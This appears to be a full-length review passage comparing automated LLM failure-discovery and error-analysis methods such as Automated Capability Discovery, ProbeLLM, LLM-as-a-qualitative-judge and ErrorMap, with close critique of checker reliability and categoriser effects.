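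Ghosh and colleagues ran this with four models: Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two are successors of the two stronger categorisers in MultiMon. Each model emphasised somewhat different features, but the lists overlapped substantially. For waterbirds, all four often named the ocean and boats. This is correct because the dataset deliberately links waterbirds with water backgrounds. Data-use rules limited the comparison on chest X-rays to GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama. For collapsed lungs, all three named the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. After the researchers used the suggestions to retrain part of each classifier, accuracy on the group of images it handled worst was above 80% for most datasets with any of the four models. GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly better on medical images.

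The choice of categoriser should matter less the more the input has been narrowed to one pattern, which would explain this agreement despite the differences among the categorisers in MultiMon. Ghosh and colleagues' retrieval step narrows the input before a language model is involved. For landbirds, the five retrieved sentences they print all mention a bamboo forest, which almost any model would notice. The 150 sentence pairs in MultiMon contain many kinds of difference, and the prompt asks for as many failures as possible, so the categoriser has to decide how finely to divide them.

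## Automated Capability Discovery: a model proposes tests and finds the failures itself

MultiMon and LADDER both give the language model evidence that a program has already collected. In Automated Capability Discovery, a language model also invents the tests, so a weakness that it never tests cannot reach the list. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls this model the scientist and the target the subject. The scientist is a proposer that starts without any results from the target but soon sees how the target did on earlier tests.

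### How the loop works

The system keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, the scientist receives the code of one task that the target solved and summaries of several other tasks. It is then prompted to propose a new task that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures.

The scientist replies with a task family, a short Python program in three parts. The first part holds the data for two tasks, the second turns the data into instructions, and the third scores an answer as 1 or 0. For example, a family on clock times might have one task about when a train arrives and another about when a film ends, and score both answers by adding up the minutes. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a short story, the third part can call GPT-4o to judge the answer because a simple program can't.

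The scientist can revise its program up to five times. It sees the target's attempts, looks for faulty code or unclear instructions, and can make the task harder or easier. The system then uses embeddings to find the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o compares the new task with them to decide whether it is "interestingly new". The target reasons step by step and tries each task several times. The success threshold is 60%, so a task that the target gets wrong a third of the time still counts as a capability.

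### GPT-4o examines itself

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was scientist, target, filter and checker. Over 5,000 generations it produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, which a clustering program sorted into 25 clusters. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 per generation and $0.34 per task kept. The success rates that Lu and colleagues give for each cluster imply that GPT-4o failed 143 of the 1,330 tasks, so each recorded failure cost about $3.

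GPT-4o did worst on advanced mathematics, where it passed 55% of 31 tasks. It passed every task in the clusters on legal text, recipes, metaphors and dialogue. In most of these areas, only a checker can grade the answer, so lenient grading may partly explain the perfect scores.

These clusters group tasks by topic and mix successes with failures, so they are not failure modes. The scientist later fills part of this gap by picking up to three surprising failures from each cluster and explaining them in a report. Lu and colleagues chose their own examples by hand because GPT-4o's judgment of what was surprising often differed from theirs.

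One of the chosen examples shows how hard it is to tell a failure of the target from a fault in the test. GPT-4o had to reverse the word order of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". The first two steps give "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", which contains "Dog" but not "dog". GPT-4o returned exactly that text, and Lu and colleagues describe the result as a failure to carry out the last step.

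But after the second step the sentence contains "Dog", not "dog". A program that replaced only exact matches would change nothing and return the same answer as GPT-4o. Most people would probably expect "Cat", so the answer is not clearly right either. A categoriser might well label this case "skips the final instruction", although the real problem could be the wording of the task.

GPT-4o clearly failed another task, which was to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12.

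### When the checker is also the target

Lu and colleagues paid people with experience of language models to review tasks from this run, and the reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. If that share holds for the whole archive, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks were faulty or doubtful, which is a large number compared with the 143 failures. A target is also more likely to fail a faulty task than a sound one, so faulty tasks are probably overrepresented among the failures.

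The reviewers also judged whether each answer was right. GPT-4o's grades matched theirs with an F1 of 0.86 and a slight bias towards passing answers. When "pass" is the category being measured, F1 can be high even if the checker misses many failures. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers consider 77 of 100 answers right and 23 wrong, and the checker passes 68 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. Precision is 68/81 and recall is 68/77, which gives an F1 of 0.86. But the checker's list of 19 failures would include nine right answers and leave out 13 of the 23 real failures. A developer who wants a list of failures therefore needs the precision and recall for failures.

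GPT-4o and the human reviewers agreed less on tasks that the reviewers rated very difficult. As the checker, GPT-4o passed about the same share of answers at every difficulty level, while the share that people judged correct fell steeply as tasks got harder. Some of this gap may come from mistakes by the reviewers, who had at most two minutes and earned $0.25 per task, which is little time and pay for checking a hard proof.

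When a model tests itself, errors on the hardest tasks matter most, because its real limits are likely to be there. GPT-4o can often catch a slip in easy arithmetic on a second reading, but if it fails because it doesn't know the right method, it probably won't know the method when it checks the answer either. The wrong answer then passes, and the archive records a capability instead of a failure. Lu and colleagues argue that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of an equation, where the checker can substitute the answer back in, but less so of a task with no quick test.

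One of the surprising successes that Lu and colleagues report looks like such a case. The task described an object 5 units tall that looks from the side like a rectangle with a triangle on top. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid with its point 3 units above the base, but also that its total height was 5 units. A pyramid looks like a triangle from the side, so the answer leaves out the block underneath and contradicts itself about the height. The answer still passed, and Lu and colleagues present it as unexpectedly good spatial reasoning.

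The checker also made the opposite mistake when it failed GPT-4o for correctly giving 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Lu and colleagues suggest that such errors can come from how the system extracts the answer from the reply.

Later systems are designed to rely less on a checker. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a very similar prompt but requires the scoring program to calculate the right answer for mathematics and coding tasks. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), the scientist writes a reference solution for each task. This only helps if the scientist can solve the task. In that system, the scientist model may also judge open-ended answers.

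### Changing the target and changing the scientist

Lu and colleagues first changed only the target. They gave all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with the same instructions and scoring. Llama did much worse than GPT-4o on multi-step reasoning, but the gap was narrower in creative writing. This compares two targets fairly on one test, but it doesn't show how the choice of scientist affects the results. It also can't reveal weaknesses in Llama that GPT-4o's tasks don't cover.

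They then ran the whole loop again with Llama as the target, so that GPT-4o could adapt its tasks to Llama's results. In a third run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist and GPT-4o was again the target. Each run had 5,000 generations. The last two columns of the table come from adding up the results for each cluster.

| Scientist | Target | Tasks kept | Clusters | Share passed | Tasks failed |
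|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% | 143 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% | 349 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% | 294 |

With Llama as the target, the pass rate fell but the topics stayed much the same: puzzles, code, history, music, recipes and legal documents. When Claude replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, GPT-4o's pass rate as the target barely changed, but the topics changed considerably. None of the clusters of tasks proposed by GPT-4o is about anything quantum, while nine of Claude's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and storytelling. Those nine hold 22% of Claude's tasks.

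A developer who read only Claude's results would get a different picture of GPT-4o's weaknesses. Advanced mathematics, GPT-4o's worst area in the first run, has no cluster in Claude's run, and neither do recipes, humour or legal documents. GPT-4o's lowest pass rate on any of Claude's clusters is 75%, for designing and analysing quantum-related cryptography. Claude may still have proposed some tasks of the missing kinds, because its largest cluster mixes 382 tasks from many fields.

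Lu and colleagues interpret the overlap more generously. They plotted all the tasks on a two-dimensional map, with similar embeddings close together, and report that Claude's tasks cover most of the regions that GPT-4o's do, as well as others. The map is rough evidence, because it discards most of the information in an embedding. Tasks that require different skills can also appear close together because they share a subject.

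GPT-4o was the filter in every run, and 57% of Claude's generations added a task to the archive, compared with 27% of GPT-4o's. Claude's larger archive doesn't necessarily mean that it tested more abilities, because a task that combines subjects in an unusual way may look new to the filter even if it only requires another plausible essay. The system also saves only complete tasks, so Claude's rate may be higher partly because it wrote working programs more often.

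The examples from Claude's run also need some care, because two of the printed successes have answers that clearly belong to other tasks. One asks about the constructed language Lojban, but the answer discusses Ithkuil, another constructed language. Every family contains two tasks, so somebody probably paired the instructions for one with the answer to the other. The same mistake may explain an example in which GPT-4o had to build a cipher from colour words but used animal words. Lu and colleagues call this a failure to follow instructions, but GPT-4o may have correctly used the words it was given.

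These runs isolate the scientist's effect fairly well, because the target, the filter and the default checker stayed the same. They are still circular, because GPT-4o graded its own open-ended answers even when Claude wrote the tasks. The project's code page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, explains how to replace both the checker and the filter, so a run with an independent checker would be easy to set up.

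### A stable list for one scientist

Lu and colleagues also repeated the self-examination three times with different random seeds. The tasks differed in detail, but their overall distribution looked much the same, and the researchers conclude that the method can produce a stable "capability signature" of a model. Each run lasted only 500 generations, and the evidence is again a two-dimensional map.

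GPT-4o was both scientist and target in all three runs, so the stability could come from either role. As scientist, GPT-4o may return to the same ideas whenever it gets the same prompt. The run with Claude as scientist suggests that this explains much of the stability, because it produced a very different collection for the same target. A signature in this sense depends on both the scientist and the target. Measuring how much each contributes would require several seeds for every pairing, but Lu and colleagues report only one full run of each.

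Given this difference, they suggest using several scientists together. This should widen the range of tests, though models trained on similar text may still overlook the same things. A generator shown hard examples can also keep returning to one kind of failure. To address this, *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) chooses a topic first and then writes a test for it.

The proposer also affects how hard the tests are. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests language models that referee a role-playing game. Adversarial tests written by Gemini models produced an average failure rate of 17.00%, compared with 2.11% for those written by GPT models. The gap appeared in every family of target models. Each generator also wrote its own scenarios, so the figures reflect both scenario difficulty and attack strength.

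That comparison found no clear tendency for models to do better or worse on tests from their own family. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did find that models have an advantage on their own tests in translation. Each of three models ranked somewhat higher when translating texts it had written itself, even when an independent program scored the translations. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally do better on benchmarks they generate. If the same happens in Automated Capability Discovery, GPT-4o's tests of itself would understate its weaknesses even if the checker graded every answer correctly.

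### ProbeLLM: tests with answers, and failures beside successes

*ProbeLLM* also has a model write the tests, but it aims to use only questions with a verifiable answer. It starts from benchmark questions and builds a tree in which each new question develops an earlier one. Some new questions are meant to reach topics the search has not covered, and others change a detail of an existing question to test whether the target also fails on close variants.

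To decide which question to develop next, the search gives each candidate v, whose parent in the tree is u, a score:

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of new questions already developed from v, and E(v) is how many of those the target got wrong. N(u) is the same count for the parent, u, and β sets how strongly the search favours questions it has rarely developed. Suppose N(u) is 20 and β is 1. A candidate with six failures in ten scores 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, while one with a single failure in two scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72. The search picks the second because two attempts are too few to show whether the target is weak there.

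The generator can run Python code and search the web to write questions and establish their answers. Five human annotators judged 93.6% of the sampled reference answers correct and agreed with the automatic grading in every case they reviewed. Wrong reference answers matter more for strong targets, which fail fewer questions. *ProbeLLM* reports an average error rate of 29% for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. If 6.4% of those questions had a wrong reference answer, and each caused a right answer to be marked wrong, they would account for about a fifth of the failures.

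After the search, a clustering program groups the failures by embeddings that include a description of each error. It leaves out failures that fit no group, so they do not contribute to any named mode. For the five targets with published figures, the share left out ranges from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rare weaknesses are probably the most likely to be left out.

A language model then names each group. It receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. These pairs help to narrow the description. In the school example, the target failed to give the length of Ben's pieces of rope in centimetres. If it can convert 2 metres to centimetres when nothing else is asked, "cannot convert units" is too broad, but "leaves out the conversion when it follows another calculation"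 fits both answers. Automated Capability Discovery also records successes but doesn't pair them with failures in this way.

The resulting descriptions are much more specific than a topic. In one, about database design, the target creates a separate table for authors but also leaves an author column in the table of books, so the same fact is stored twice. The description also includes a possible cause, which is that the target copies common templates without checking the rules. The failures are direct evidence of the duplication, but testing the cause would require a new experiment.

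### Which steps depend on GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 is the main question generator in *ProbeLLM*. It also compares the target's answers with the reference answers and writes the error descriptions that are embedded. If GPT-5.2 consistently misreads errors, that could affect which failures are grouped together. *ProbeLLM* doesn't identify the model that writes the final descriptions.

The researchers varied only the generator, replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then with Llama 3.3 70B, and ran each against four targets. The table gives the average error rate and the number of failure clusters.

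| Target | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the questions | Llama 3.3 70B writes the questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41%, 9 clusters | 56%, 12 clusters |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31%, 6 clusters | 56%, 11 clusters |
| GPT-5.2 | 32%, 10 clusters | 46%, 10 clusters |
| Ministral 8B | 55%, 13 clusters | 61%, 14 clusters |

*ProbeLLM* concludes that the method is robust to the choice of generator, because both alternatives found many failures in every target. It also says the method scales with stronger generators, but these figures don't support that. Llama 3.3 70B is the weaker of the two, yet all four targets made more errors on its questions. Those questions may have been harder, but a weaker generator may also write more unclear questions and wrong reference answers. The results of the human review aren't broken down by generator, so they can't show what caused the extra errors.

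The choice of generator made a large difference for some targets. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly twice as many failure clusters with Llama's questions as with Claude's. GPT-5.2 had ten clusters with either generator, but only five in a separate comparison of successive OpenAI models on the same four benchmarks. If GPT-5.2 was the generator there too, as in the main experiments, it found half as many kinds of failure in itself as Llama and Claude did. That would fit the idea that a model overlooks its own weaknesses, although single runs with small counts are weak evidence.

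*ProbeLLM* compares how many clusters each generator produced, not which failure modes they represent, so generators with equal counts can still have found different failures. For example, the ten clusters that Claude's questions revealed in GPT-5.2 might concern databases and chemistry, and the ten from Llama's questions might concern grammar and history. *ProbeLLM* also doesn't have different models describe the same failures, so it can't show how much the wording and grouping of the final list depend on the model that describes them.

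## LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge: nine models compared with human error analysis

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) compared how different models describe the same failures, a comparison missing from *ProbeLLM*. They collected 297 failures, explained each one themselves, and compared their explanations with those of nine language models. They also had three of the models group explanations into failure modes, and compared these groups with their own.

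### A report that grows one failure at a time

The method starts with outputs that have already failed automatic scoring. In the 2026 version of the study, Chirkova and colleagues say they keep this filter because models tend to invent problems in fully correct outputs. A language model receives each failed output with the task, the reference answer and a short note on how the scoring works. It has to name the single most important and clearly visible issue and summarize it in a sentence or two.

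The model then works through these summaries one by one. It sees the failure modes found so far and decides whether the new summary fits one of them. If it does, that mode's count rises by one. Otherwise, the model writes a name and a short description for a new mode. Four of the teacher's arithmetic failures show how a report might grow:

| Failure | Summary of the issue | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
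| Pens | Ignores the two returned pens | Omitted condition: 1 |
| Rope | Answers in metres, not centimetres | Omitted condition: 1; Wrong unit: 1 |
| Seats | Does not subtract the broken seats | Omitted condition: 2; Wrong unit: 1 |
| Miles | Divides by 1.6 instead of multiplying | Omitted condition: 2; Wrong unit: 1; Conversion error: 1 |

If Miles had come before Rope, the model might have created a mode called "Conversion error" and then added Rope to it, since the target failed to convert there too, leaving the report with two modes instead of three. The method never merges modes or rewrites a description, so an early choice affects every later one. The prompt also tells the model to pick an existing mode only if it is "REALLY sure", which favours longer lists.

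### Failures with a single cause

The 297 failures come from 12 datasets, whose tasks include translation, school mathematics, turning pizza orders into a formal code, and answering questions using retrieved documents. Four open models, two of them very small, produced the failures. Many of the failures are obvious, such as a reply in the wrong language or the same link repeated over and over. Stronger models probably fail in subtler ways that are harder to explain.

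The researchers annotated the failures themselves, with one person explaining each. They skipped outputs with several issues, outputs whose reference answer looked wrong, and outputs they lacked the expertise to judge.

Leaving out outputs with several issues makes the task easier than it is in practice, because there is no need to choose which fault matters most. A real output might rely on the wrong document, leave out half of a list and stop mid-sentence, and sensible people could disagree about which of these to report. Developers also don't know in advance which failures have a single cause.

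When Chirkova and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list every issue in an output, it tended to list three whatever the output. They argue that one issue per output is enough, because a common issue will recur and the model will name it in at least one output. But an issue that usually appears alongside a more serious one could still go unreported.

### Nine models explain the same failures

The table shows how often each model's explanation of a failure matched the human one, according to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared them. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

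| Model | Explanations that match |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 30.7% |

The three Qwen models show the effect of size most clearly because they belong to one family. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters added 25 points, and going from 7 to 32 billion added another 13. The benefit seems to run out beyond that, since Qwen-2.5-32B, which anyone can download, did at least as well as GPT-4o and Gemini, the leading commercial models in the test. Other factors matter too, as the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 42.1% to 58.1%. All nine models are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the individual scores.

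The kind of task made a much larger difference than the choice among the top three models. GPT-4o matched the human explanation for 94.1% of the pizza orders but only 19.0% of the answers to lifestyle questions from web forums. A forum answer can be inadequate in many ways, so its failure is harder to identify than a missing field in a formal order. Chirkova and colleagues used the lifestyle dataset as one of three for adjusting their prompts, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the low score. On translation, Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly better than GPT-4o, at 71% to 66%, a difference of only two failures.

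Some of the wrong explanations are illogical. In one case, the scoring program looked for a name written in Russian, but the target model had written it in English. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B both blamed extra information in the answer, which can't cause such a failure because the program only checks whether the name appears somewhere. Comparing the two explanations would not have exposed the mistake, because both models made it.

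Models also tended to attribute errors to the target when the fault lay elsewhere. In a biomedical example, the question was ambiguous, and the target's answer and the reference answer each followed a reasonable reading of it. Both models reported that the target had left out a required term. The prompt may encourage this because it begins by stating that the answer was marked wrong, although it adds that the problem could be in the question itself.

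### Are the gaps larger than the checker's error?

A checker model compares two explanations of the same failure, one from a person and one from a model, and outputs yes or no for whether they describe the same thing. Chirkova and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it was not among the nine models, so no model would grade its own work. To test possible checkers, they had a person judge 50 pairs of explanations. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with that person on 85 to 90% of the pairs, while Solar-10.7B, a smaller open model, agreed on 60%.

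The results don't show which of the top three models is best. Of 297 failures, Qwen-2.5-32B matched on 204, GPT-4o on 197 and Gemini on 193, a difference of only 11 between first and third. If the checker had an error rate of 10 to 15%, it would give 30 to 45 wrong verdicts for each model. Some of these errors will affect all three models equally and cancel out, but the rest could still change the order. Each percentage also has a standard error of about 2.7 points because the number of failures is limited.

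Another sign of the uncertainty is that the study gives two sets of figures for GPT-4o on three of the datasets. For questions about course syllabuses, one figure is 77.8% (seven of nine failures) and the other is 33% (three of nine). Across all 12 datasets, GPT-4o has 197 matches with one set and 193 with the other, a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and Gemini.

The 38-point gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models is far too big to come from the checker's errors. Random errors by a checker make models look more alike. If the checker is wrong on 12.5% of matches and 12.5% of non-matches, a model whose explanations truly match in 80% of cases would score 0.80 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0.125 = 72.5%, and one whose explanations truly match in 60% would score 57.5%. The measured gap would be 15 points instead of 20.

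Systematic errors are more worrying, because they could favour one way of describing failures. In one case, a length limit had cut off an answer. The annotator wrote that generation had stopped too early, and GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete. The checker did not match the two explanations, although the researchers consider both correct. In another case, the annotator decided that the scoring had wrongly rejected a correct answer, while Qwen-2.5-7B attributed the failure to the target model misclassifying vermouth. The checker matched these explanations even though they contradict each other.

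An explanation can differ from the human one and still be acceptable. When the same checker compared two annotators' explanations of 100 failures, only 57% matched, so a score of 66% doesn't mean that a third of GPT-4o's explanations were wrong. This disagreement may also be why the strongest models score so close together, since even a perfect analyst would not always choose the same issue or wording as a particular annotator.

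### Grouping the explanations

In the grouping test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-2.5-7B all grouped the same explanations, which GPT-4o had written. This separates the effect of grouping from the effect of explaining, but mistakes in those explanations limit how well any of the three models can do.

Chirkova and colleagues compared each result with the human grouping using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which corrects the Rand index (RI) for chance. scikit-learn's *adjusted_rand_score*, the software function they used, calculates it as follows:

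ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

The two groupings of the teacher's six answers agree on nine of the 15 pairs of answers. Random groupings with the same group sizes would agree on 8.2 on average, so these two did better than chance by 0.8 pairs out of a possible 6.8, which gives a score of 0.12. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0.

The researchers also tested the models on synthetic data. They defined a set of issues, had GPT-4o rephrase each one many times, and checked whether a categoriser could group the versions by issue. The table compares giving the categoriser explanations one at a time with giving it all of them in a single prompt.

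| Model | Method | ARI, human data | ARI, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One by one | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | All at once | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | One by one | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All at once | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | One by one | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All at once | 0.07 | 0.01 |

On the human data, the three models are practically tied when they work one by one, because each score varies by about 0.05. All the scores are low, but the score for the teacher's two sensible groupings was also low, at 0.12, so the models may have used a different principle from the annotator.

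The synthetic data separates the models better because each explanation has a clear right group. GPT-4o and Gemini did about equally well when grouping explanations one by one, and Qwen did worse. GPT-4o wrote the rephrased explanations, which could have given it an advantage, but Gemini's similar scores suggest any advantage was small. The test leaves out the hard part of real error analysis, which is deciding where one failure mode ends and another begins.

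The grouping method mattered as much as the model. Qwen's score fell from 0.50 to 0.01 when it had to group everything at once, while Gemini's rose from 0.70 to 0.83. With everything in one prompt, GPT-4o grouped 100 synthetic explanations perfectly but scored only 0.05 on 1,000. A developer with a small model or a long list of failures therefore has good reason to group failures one at a time, but Gemini did better with the single prompt on both kinds of data.

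### Human and model categories side by side

In one dataset, the target model's task is to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The reports by GPT-4o and the human annotator look very similar at first. The table pairs their categories by meaning.

| Human annotator | Count | GPT-4o | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence not detoxified | 7 | Inadequate toxicity mitigation | 12 |
| English instead of Russian | 6 | Language preservation failure | 6 |
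| Changed meaning | 5 | Contextual meaning alteration | 5 |
| Extra comment | 4 | Extraneous commentary inclusion | 4 |
| Refusal to answer | 6 | Inconsistent task refusal | 2 |
| Part of the sentence omitted | 3 | Tone modification through omission | 1 |

The annotator and GPT-4o differed mainly on refusals. The annotator counted six and GPT-4o counted two, but GPT-4o counted five more sentences that remained toxic than the annotator did. GPT-4o probably put some refusals in that category, since a target model that refuses also leaves the sentence toxic. The distinction matters to developers because clearer instructions might help a model that leaves insults in, while one that refuses may need different safety training.

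Categories of similar size can also contain different failures. In the biomedical dataset, the annotator attributed 12 failures to the lack of a word-for-word match with the reference answer. GPT-4o's closest category, "Format Discrepancy Mismatch", has 13, but only nine failures are in both. The other four in GPT-4o's category include two answers that gave a different list from the reference and one answer to an ambiguous question.

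Qwen-2.5-7B sorted the same biomedical explanations into nine categories, compared with GPT-4o's six. It spread the annotator's 12 word-for-word failures over five categories, including "FormatVariationError", "ExactSubstringMatchError" and "DateFormatError". Both models read the same text, so the difference shows the effect of the categoriser. A developer with Qwen's report might not realise that one overly strict scoring rule caused most of the rejections.

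The school mathematics results show that a model can explain failures well and still group them differently from a person. GPT-4o matched 88.2% of the human explanations, but its grouping had an ARI of only 0.04. The annotator's explanations distinguish wrong formulas, missing steps and arithmetic slips. Two of GPT-4o's categories, "Calculation Error in Financial Estimation" and "Miscalculation in Time Estimation", mostly reflect the topic of the question.

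A report can be useful without matching a human one. Chirkova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write reports on three further tasks, then revised the prompts and settings using only those reports. On questions about dates, the target's score rose from 4% to 62% after two revisions. Part of this gain came from fixing the answer format, because the largest entry in the first report, with 29 failures, was for correct answers that the scoring had rejected when the target wrote out the date as well as the letter of its choice. The score on film recommendations, already 78%, rose only to 80%. The researchers didn't repeat this with reports from other models, so a weaker categoriser might have led them to the same repairs.

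### Fixed labels for faulty code

Differences between models are easier to measure when the models choose from fixed labels, because a program can compare their choices with experts' choices. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, needed a labeller for 86,726 pieces of code written by seven language models that either failed to compile or crashed. They adapted two existing taxonomies, one for each kind of error. Two experts independently labelled 300 examples of each kind and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each labeller exactly matched the experts' labels.

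| Error | Labeller | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Compilation | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 88% | 59% | 79% |
| Runtime | GPT-4.1-mini | 81% | 91% | 83% | 84% |
| Runtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 80% | 53% | 72% |

GPT-4.1-mini's average lead is 13 points for compilation errors and 16 for runtime errors. Each average covers 300 examples, so these gaps are too large to be due to chance. Gemini had been almost level with GPT-4o at explaining failures, but GPT-4.1-mini is a different model and the tasks also differ. Fixed labels also remove two sources of noise, because no checker has to compare wordings and the standard is a joint decision instead of one person's opinion.

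Changing the prompt had less effect than changing the model. When Nogueira and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step, its average for compilation errors fell by four points, with a drop of ten points in Rust. Its average for runtime errors stayed the same.

An accurate labeller can still distort the percentages. When a program crashed with a segmentation fault, a message that gives little information about the cause, GPT-4.1-mini tended to choose "out of bounds", meaning that the program tried to use a position outside a list or other block of data. The experts put 33 of the 75 C++ crashes in this category. GPT-4.1-mini's precision of 0.78 and recall of 0.97 imply that it put about 41 there, which raises the share from 44% to 55%. Nogueira and colleagues corrected the full results for such errors and report that the overall trends stayed the same. They don't report accuracy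 separately for code the labeller wrote itself, although GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini were both among the seven targets.

Newer labellers also differ most on the less common labels. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether errors by vision-language models were genuine or came from a bad or ambiguous question. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 88.2% of 127 questions and Claude on 84.3%. The majority considered 84.3% of the errors genuine, so a labeller that always gave that answer would have done as well as Claude. Claude attributed the error to the question in 10.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 2.6%.

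Deciding why an answer is wrong is generally harder than deciding whether it is wrong. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), model judges agreed with people on whether a riddle had been solved, with a kappa of about 0.80, but on the type of response, including the kind of error, kappa was only 0.38 to 0.52. Human annotators showed a similar drop.

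## ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas: one taxonomy for 83 models, rebuilt with a different categoriser

ErrorMap, a method by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, has a language model write the taxonomy as well as label the failures, whereas the labellers of faulty code chose from taxonomies that people had already written. The researchers used ErrorMap to build ErrorAtlas, a list of failure modes for 83 target models, then rebuilt the list with a different categoriser to see how much it would change.

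### From a wrong answer to a category

ErrorMap first analyses each wrong answer separately. The categoriser, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It works out what a correct answer must contain and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then identifies the first major error that led to the wrong result and gives it a short summary and a free-form label.

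One published example is a problem from Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The target, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, had to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. The only solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The target noted that no number can exceed 12, assumed a is the largest, and ruled out 12 and 11. With a = 10 it found the solution and wrote out all three orderings, but its final answer gave only (1, 10, 10).

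The categoriser derived six requirements from this problem. It judged that the target had met three (setting the upper limit, ordering the variables and finding the basic solution), partly met two (searching every case and listing every order) and left out one, a statement that no other solutions exist. It labelled the error "Incomplete solution set", and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use the case to illustrate the category "missing required element".

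That label is reasonable, but another would have been too. The target stopped searching at a = 10, although it still had to rule out a = 9. It could ignore smaller values because 3 × 8³ is only 1,536. The incomplete search comes earlier in the answer than the incomplete list, so a categoriser looking for the first error might have written "incomplete case search", which belongs under "incomplete reasoning". But the prompt also requires the error to have caused the wrong result, which favours the label that gpt-oss-120b chose. The categoriser overlooked that the target never tried b = 9 or b = 8 with a = 10.

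The next stage groups the labels into categories. The categoriser reads the labels in batches of 500, writes at most 25 categories from the first batch, and revises them with each later batch. It then checks the list for vague or overlapping categories, without seeing the labels. In a separate step, the same model acts as labeller and assigns each error to the best category, or to "Other" if none fits. ErrorMap can repeat the process inside each category to create subcategories, up to three levels deep.

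The prompt partly determines the categories. It requires names that describe a skill instead of a subject, so a mistake about anatomy should be called a "Factual Error", not "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". This rule prevents groupings like the teacher's "travel" questions. But the prompt also contains the name of one of the final categories, so the appearance of "factual error" in ErrorAtlas is weak evidence that the categoriser found it in the data.

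### The 17 categories

ErrorAtlas is based on 7,049 wrong answers from 35 datasets. Fourteen of the datasets test whether a model can call software functions correctly, and eight concern medicine. The rest cover general abilities, tables and programming. Building the taxonomy took about 7,200 calls to gpt-oss-120b and three hours. The table lists the ten most common categories.

| Category | Share of errors | Datasets (of 35) |
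|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 31 |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 27 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 25 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 21 |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22 |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | 23 |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | 7.1% | 24 |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 22 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0% | 17 |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7% | 11 |

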